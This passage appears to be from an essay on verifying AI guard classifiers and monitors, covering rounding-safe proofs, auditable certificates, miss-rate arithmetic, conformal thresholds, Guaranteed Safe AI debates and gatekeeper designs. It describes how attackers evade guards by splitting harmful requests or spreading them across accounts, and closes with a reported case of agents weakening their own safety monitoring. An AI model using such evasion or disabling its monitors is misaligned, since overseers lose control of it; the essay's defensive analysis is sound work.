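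To cover the live probe, the verifier must also account for rounding in each of the guard's own operations. Jia and Rinard warn that such a proof depends on how the software runs the network, so switching to bfloat16 or a faster convolution algorithm can invalidate it. They also reject verifying a slightly larger region than the one claimed, because nobody has proved that the extra margin is enough to absorb the rounding error.

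Their cleanest solution is to restrict the guard to numbers on a fixed grid. If every activation and weight is a multiple of 1/16, each product is a multiple of 1/256, and so is the exact sum. As long as the rounding error is below 1/512, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of 1/256 recovers the exact answer on any chip. The coarser numbers may make the guard less accurate.

A proof can also cover the verifier's code. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) used Dafny, a language that checks proofs about code, to write a certifier for networks with a Lipschitz bound. They showed that attackers could exploit errors in earlier, unverified certifiers.

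One source of error is power iteration, a common way to estimate the most a weight matrix can stretch a vector. It applies the matrix repeatedly to a starting vector and measures the stretch. Suppose a matrix multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second unchanged. Starting from (0, 1), power iteration returns 1 however long it runs, although the true factor is 3. The certified radius is then three times too large. A safe method must never underestimate the factor. One such method takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is about 3.16 here.

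A proof about the certifier's code doesn't cover rounding in the guard unless the proof models that rounding.

### A certificate that outsiders can recheck

An outsider would need the following to recheck a certificate:

- the exact model file, with a cryptographic fingerprint that the operator can compare with the live guard's;
- the specification, including the threshold, the number format and the way the developer built each region;
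- the version of the backbone, the layer and token position that the guard reads, and any steps that rescale or average its inputs;
- the chips, software versions and batch sizes in use, with the measured noise and the margin that allows for it;
- the verifier's version and settings, with a proof log and a checker, or a short exact calculation if the guard is linear;
- any counterexamples, with the software that reproduces them.

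Companies may not want to publish a guard's weights, since attackers could use them to search for prompts it misses. An independent auditor could run the checks under a confidentiality agreement.

The certificate should also state which changes end its validity:

| Change | What the developer has to redo |
|---|---|
| Retraining the guard or rounding its weights | Every proof |
| Raising the threshold | Proofs that the guard flags harmful regions |
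| Lowering the threshold | Proofs that the guard passes benign regions |
| Retraining the backbone | The regions, and then every proof |
| Changing the preprocessing | The regions, and then every proof |
| Changing the chips, number format or batch sizes | The noise measurements, and the proofs if the noise exceeds the margin |

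## What a verified guard adds to the safety of the whole system

Suppose an auditor has rechecked a certificate and confirmed that it applies to the live guard. Then the guard provably flags every input in a region R. The argument's fourth premise is that this guarantee limits the harm the whole system can do.

### From a correct guard to less harm

Getting from the certificate to a safer system takes four more assumptions.

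1. Harmful inputs fall in R. The single box that Kezins and colleagues drew for Llama contained only 23% of the held-back harmful examples. Splitting the box into clusters raised this to 28% at best, and the boxes then excluded only about 64% of benign examples, down from 89%. The held-back examples came from the same dataset as the others, so the share for unfamiliar attacks could be lower still.

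2. The system consults the guard. A company might screen its public chatbot but forget an internal tool that calls the same model.

3. An alarm leads to action. Some monitors read logs after the event, so a correct alarm can come after an agent has deleted the files.

4. Harm doesn't arrive in harmless-looking pieces. The split requests that beat the first Constitutional Classifiers broke this assumption. A certificate can even help such an attacker. If a developer has proved that the guard passes a region of ordinary chemistry questions, anyone who can break a plan into questions from that region knows that every one will pass. To rule this out, a specification would have to cover whole conversations, and the attacker could still spread the questions over several accounts.

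### Average traffic and determined attackers

If a share c of harmful requests falls in certified regions, and the guard misses a share m of the rest, then

overall miss rate = (1 − c) × m

With c = 60% and m = 5%, the guard misses 2% of harmful requests. The proof doesn't lower this figure, because the guard has the same weights before and after verification. The operator could also have estimated it by testing. If the guard missed 20 of 1,000 randomly chosen harmful requests, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.2% to 3.1%. Even with a proof, the operator needs a similar test to estimate c.

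The proof adds a guarantee that nobody can find a miss inside the regions, however hard they search. But an attacker can search elsewhere. Outside the regions, each try has a 5% chance of success, so the chance of at least one success in 50 independent tries is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%

The table shows how this changes with the size of the certified regions and the miss rate outside them.

| Harmful traffic in certified regions | Miss rate elsewhere | Overall miss rate | Attacker's chance in 50 tries |
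|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 2% | 92% |
| 90% | 5% | 0.5% | 92% |
| None | 0.5% | 0.5% | 22% |
| 60% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 22% |

Extending the certified regions from 60% to 90% of harmful traffic removes three quarters of the misses, but it doesn't help against an attacker who can avoid those regions. Improving the guard outside the regions greatly reduces that attacker's success.

Real tries aren't independent, so the chance of success is higher than 92% for an attacker who learns from each refusal and lower for one who keeps sending nearly the same prompt. If the operator closes an account after three flagged requests, an attacker has a 14% chance of success per account and needs 17 accounts to make 50 tries.

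Failures around the guard can outweigh its own mistakes. Suppose the guard misses 2% of harmful requests, another 1% never reach it, and 5% of its alarms lead to no action. If these failures are independent, the system stops

0.98 × 0.99 × 0.95 = 92.2%

of harmful requests and lets 7.8% through. With a perfect guard, 6% would still get through.

### Proofs about two guards together

A second guard helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) points out that if two redundant components each fail at most once in n cases, and their failures are independent, they fail together at most once in n² cases. One of its examples is a set of models that detect malicious inputs. Two independent guards that each miss 5% of attacks would both miss only 0.25%, and the attacker's chance of getting past both at least once in 50 tries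 would fall to 12%. But if the second guard misses half of the attacks that get past the first, both miss 2.5%, and the attacker's chance is 72%.

A verifier can check a pair of guards directly, without assuming independence:

for every x in R, f(x) > 0 or g(x) > 0

A pair of guards can pass verification even when neither guard passes alone. Suppose two probes read one activation, x₁, which lies between 0 and 1. One flags an input when x₁ − 0.5 is above zero, and the other when 0.6 − x₁ is above zero. Each misses part of the range. For both to miss, x₁ would have to be at most 0.5 and at least 0.6, which is impossible, so the pair flags everything. For two linear probes on thousands of activations, a linear program can quickly check whether both can miss at once. The proof covers the system's behaviour only if a flag from either probe is enough to block a request, so it wouldn't cover a design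 that averages the two scores.

### Guarantees from random samples

Testing can also give a guarantee, but a statistical one. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. A guard that misses none of 10,000 randomly drawn harmful requests therefore has a miss rate below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence.

The test doesn't need access to the guard's weights, and it can cover the whole product, including the backbone, the surrounding software and any other guards. However, the bound holds only for traffic like the test sample. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has driven a million miles without a human intervening. If other drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them, the old record no longer supports the same conclusion. Guards face a harder version of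 this problem because attackers change their prompts in response to the guard. ChatGPT went through months of testing before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day.

Conformal methods use a sample to set the guard's threshold. The developer collects n harmful examples that weren't used in training, scores them, and chooses the highest acceptable miss rate α. The threshold is the kth-lowest score, where

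k = α(n + 1), rounded down

With 999 examples and α = 1%, k is 10. If a new harmful request comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000 scores. The chance that it falls below the tenth-lowest example is therefore at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%. This bound holds for any guard, however large or inaccurate, but an inaccurate guard will need such a low threshold that it raises many false alarms.

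The "pessimistic" threshold in Kezins and colleagues' study comes from the same calculation with n = 100 and k = 1. It limits the chance of missing a new example to about 1%, but causes many false alarms for BERT and GPT-2.

The conformal guarantee is also an average over all kinds of harmful request. If 1% of the examples concern nerve agents, a guard could miss every one and still meet a 1% limit. The developer can set a separate threshold for each category, but a 1% limit then requires at least 99 correctly labelled examples per category. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, conjectures that no system can prove that its own confidence scores are accurate without labelled data from outside.

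Unlike sampling or conformal calibration, a proof protects against an attacker who looks for unusual prompts, as long as those prompts are inside R. The proof and the statistical methods therefore cover different risks.

### What verification is useful for now

Verification can be worthwhile even if the regions it covers contain little of the harmful traffic, because developers can train a classifier head on the counterexamples from failed proofs. Similar training helped Casadio and colleagues verify more of their boxes.

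Developers can also use old proofs as regression checks, which test whether an update has broken something that used to work. Checking a linear head with 4,096 weights against 10,000 saved boxes takes about 80 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in under a second. If a retrained head fails on a box that the old one passed, the developer can identify that box before releasing the update.

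Guards can rank differently depending on the measure. Kezins and colleagues report that their Llama classifier scores a random harmful example above a random benign one 99% of the time, compared with 96% for BERT and 82% for GPT-2. GPT-2 ranks first on their mixture certificates, but it also raised the most false alarms. A fair comparison would first set the thresholds so that all three had the same false-alarm rate.

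Counterexamples and proofs are also good evidence for an audit, because others can reproduce them. Ladner and colleagues published the software that runs the verification competition, so anyone with a suitable server can test a verifier in the same way. An auditor of guards could ask for similar software.

### Simple controllers that override complex ones

The most encouraging precedents come from systems in which a simple, verified component can override a complex one. In one version, called the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the machine, a monitor checks for danger, and a backup controller takes over when necessary.

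Take a car whose speed is capped at 20 metres per second and whose brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs

20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres

to stop. If the monitor checks the distance to a stationary obstacle ten times a second, the car can travel another 2 metres between checks. A rule that applies the brakes whenever the next check might come too late, at 42 metres or less, therefore prevents a collision, whatever the main controller does. The main controller could be a neural network with billions of parameters, since the proof never uses its weights. It does assume that the brakes work, that the distance sensor is accurate and that the obstacle stays still.

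Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar design for self-driving cars, in which a backup system maintains a smaller set of safety rules when conditions fall outside the main system's assumptions. Aviation offers a precedent for verified software. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* cites HACMS, a US defence research programme whose verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter that carries people. One component was seL4, a small operating-system core that keeps programs from interfering with each other.

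Language-model guards have the simple fallback this design needs, but not the simple trigger. The fallback is to refuse the request, which is much like braking, although it can also deny someone legitimate help. A car can measure its distance to an obstacle, but no sensor measures how harmful a request is, so the guard has to learn to judge this from examples. This means that a learned component decides when to overrule the chatbot, whereas in the car the learned component is the one being overruled.

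The design suits agents better, because some dangerous actions are simple to describe. A short program can check whether a command deletes files outside a permitted folder or sends money to an unapproved account, without evaluating the agent's text.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world, and not only about its outputs. They call this family of approaches Guaranteed Safe AI. It has three components:

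- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

The certificate can be a proof that a violation is impossible or an upper limit on its probability. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to check. The one-line calculation for a linear head arguably reaches level 10.

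But a guard's certificate has no world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without one, a verifier can only check relations between inputs and outputs. They discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. The world model would need to be very detailed, because whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. A proof that an answer helps nobody make a nerve agent would need a model of what readers already know, what equipment they have and what else they can look up.

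A world model can allow for its own errors. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a system that provably stays safe for n steps in the model stays safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

The guarantee for 1,000 steps is about 90% when ε = 0.0001, but only 37% when ε = 0.001. An agent can take a thousand steps in one long task, so even a small modelling error can leave a weak guarantee.

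### Critics of the programme and their opponents

Critics doubt that anyone can build good enough world models. They argue that a proof applies to a mathematical description, and nobody has a complete description of a human body or a society, or the measurements needed to start a simulation of one. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argued in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the biology in some proposals would take roughly a thousand years of progress.

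Nora Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), argues that a world model can be sound without being precise. For example, a model might guarantee that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. That bound is enough to show the system is safe if every temperature below 50 is safe. Bound propagation relies on the same reasoning.

As with bound propagation, sound limits can be too loose to prove anything. A sound model of what people might do with a chatbot's answers would have to include every possible misuse, and a verifier using it might reject most useful answers. In the discussion below Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds dismisses the claim that useful sound models are feasible. He complains that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite general AI to argue that it is needed. Another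 commenter asks how anyone could build a sound model of human psychology, and Ammann's temperature example doesn't show how to do this.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that they are accurate enough to support a guarantee. Their other reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world well, so accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an AI needs to find only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every plan.

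Some critics also say the programme promises a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that the specification can include probabilities, so the aim is a measurable limit on harm. A limited failure rate is more realistic, but someone still has to estimate the probabilities, and estimates from past data have the same weakness as random tests of a guard.

Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, concedes in the same discussion that verifying large transformers probably isn't practical. He proposes instead a gatekeeper between the AI and the world. The AI submits a proof that each proposed action meets the specification, and the gatekeeper checks the proof before allowing the action. For a machine that makes DNA, the specification could be a list of sequences that a biosafety board has approved. The gatekeeper wouldn't need to predict which sequences are dangerous, but researchers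 would have to wait for approval of every new one. A general chatbot limited to a list of approved answers would be almost useless.

The programme's largest funding effort, the Safeguarded AI project at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has moved towards problems that are easier to specify. Dalrymple, who originally directed the project, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it dropped a plan to develop specialised AI systems for this work because ordinary frontier models were improving faster than expected. The project moved £18 million into verification tools. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure.

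In May 2026, Ammann, by then the project's director, wrote that countries had become less likely to agree in time to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. The project now focuses on cybersecurity first. Ammann also expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully. This is already true of linear guards, because almost all the uncertainty is in the choice of region.

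### Certificates for the software around a model

Koomullil leaves the language model unverified and proves properties of the software around it. The model's output crosses a "trust boundary" as structured data, such as a list of factual claims or a proposed file operation. On the other side of the boundary, the proof checker Lean verifies a certificate for each step. The certificates list their assumptions by name. Five of these assumptions depend on the judgement of people or machine-learning models, such as whether one sentence is a paraphrase of another.

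The part for AI agents comes closest to a gatekeeper. An agent can only propose an action, and a small program, the guard, checks it against stated conditions before it is carried out. If every action has to pass through the guard, then every action is checked and the guard blocks any that fail.

Koomullil tested this on a sandboxed file system by injecting unsafe actions. The checker blocked 67% of them, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns, but fell well short of the study's 95% target. The checker never blocked a legitimate deletion. The unsafe actions that got through met every condition the developer had written down, and a valid proof that an action meets those conditions can't make up for a missing one. The logs showed which conditions needed extending, so a developer could close those gaps, but unsafe actions that nobody had thought to test could still get through.

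Another part of the proposal limits how far a small change can spread through a series of steps. Each step i has a margin mᵢ, the largest change in its input that leaves its decision the same, and a gain gᵢ, the most by which it can magnify a change. The whole series tolerates an initial change of at least

smallest value over i of mᵢ / (g₁ × g₂ × … × gᵢ₋₁)

Suppose three steps have margins of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the first two have gains of 2 and 3. The three limits are 0.2, 0.3/2 = 0.15 and 0.4/(2 × 3) ≈ 0.067, so the series tolerates a change of about 0.067. Longer series usually tolerate less. The formula also requires a gain for every step, and nobody can currently prove a useful value for a large transformer.

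The results for text embeddings depend on the length of the text. Koomullil compared edits that preserve a text's meaning with edits that change it. The condition for telling the two apart held in 98–100% of cases for long paragraphs, but in only 20–30% for short adversarial queries. Guards must also handle short adversarial prompts, so this part of the proposal doesn't close the embedding gap.

A third test, on question answering, went better. The checker caught every contradiction Koomullil had inserted between an answer's claims and its sources, and wrongly blocked 6.4% of cases. A simpler method based on text similarity had to wrongly block 26.6% to catch them all. All six hypotheses passed in the last version of the experiment, but Koomullil had revised them over several versions, so this is weaker evidence than if they had passed in the first.

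The proposal also includes an "assurance card", a record that would accompany each response and give a verdict such as "certified" or "abstain". Koomullil has specified the card but not yet implemented it in Lean, and the worked examples use invented numbers. For now, the most useful part of the proposal for guards is the rule that an agent can't act without the checker's permission.

### When an agent can switch off its monitor

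A certificate for a monitor's weights doesn't keep the monitor running. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). If those monitors had been verified, their certificates would have remained true, because turning a monitor off doesn't change its weights.

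One safeguard is to make the agent's tools depend on the monitor. The server that carries out an agent's commands could require a signed approval from the monitor for each one, and run the command only if

- the signature is valid;
- the approval is for exactly this command;
- the monitor issued it within the last ten seconds.

If the monitor stops, the approvals stop, and so does the agent. The conditions the server checks involve keys, identifiers and times, so engineers can verify its code with conventional methods, without defining harm. The monitor may still approve a dangerous command by mistake. The server and the signing key must be on a machine that the agent can't modify, or the agent could remove the check or sign its own approvals.
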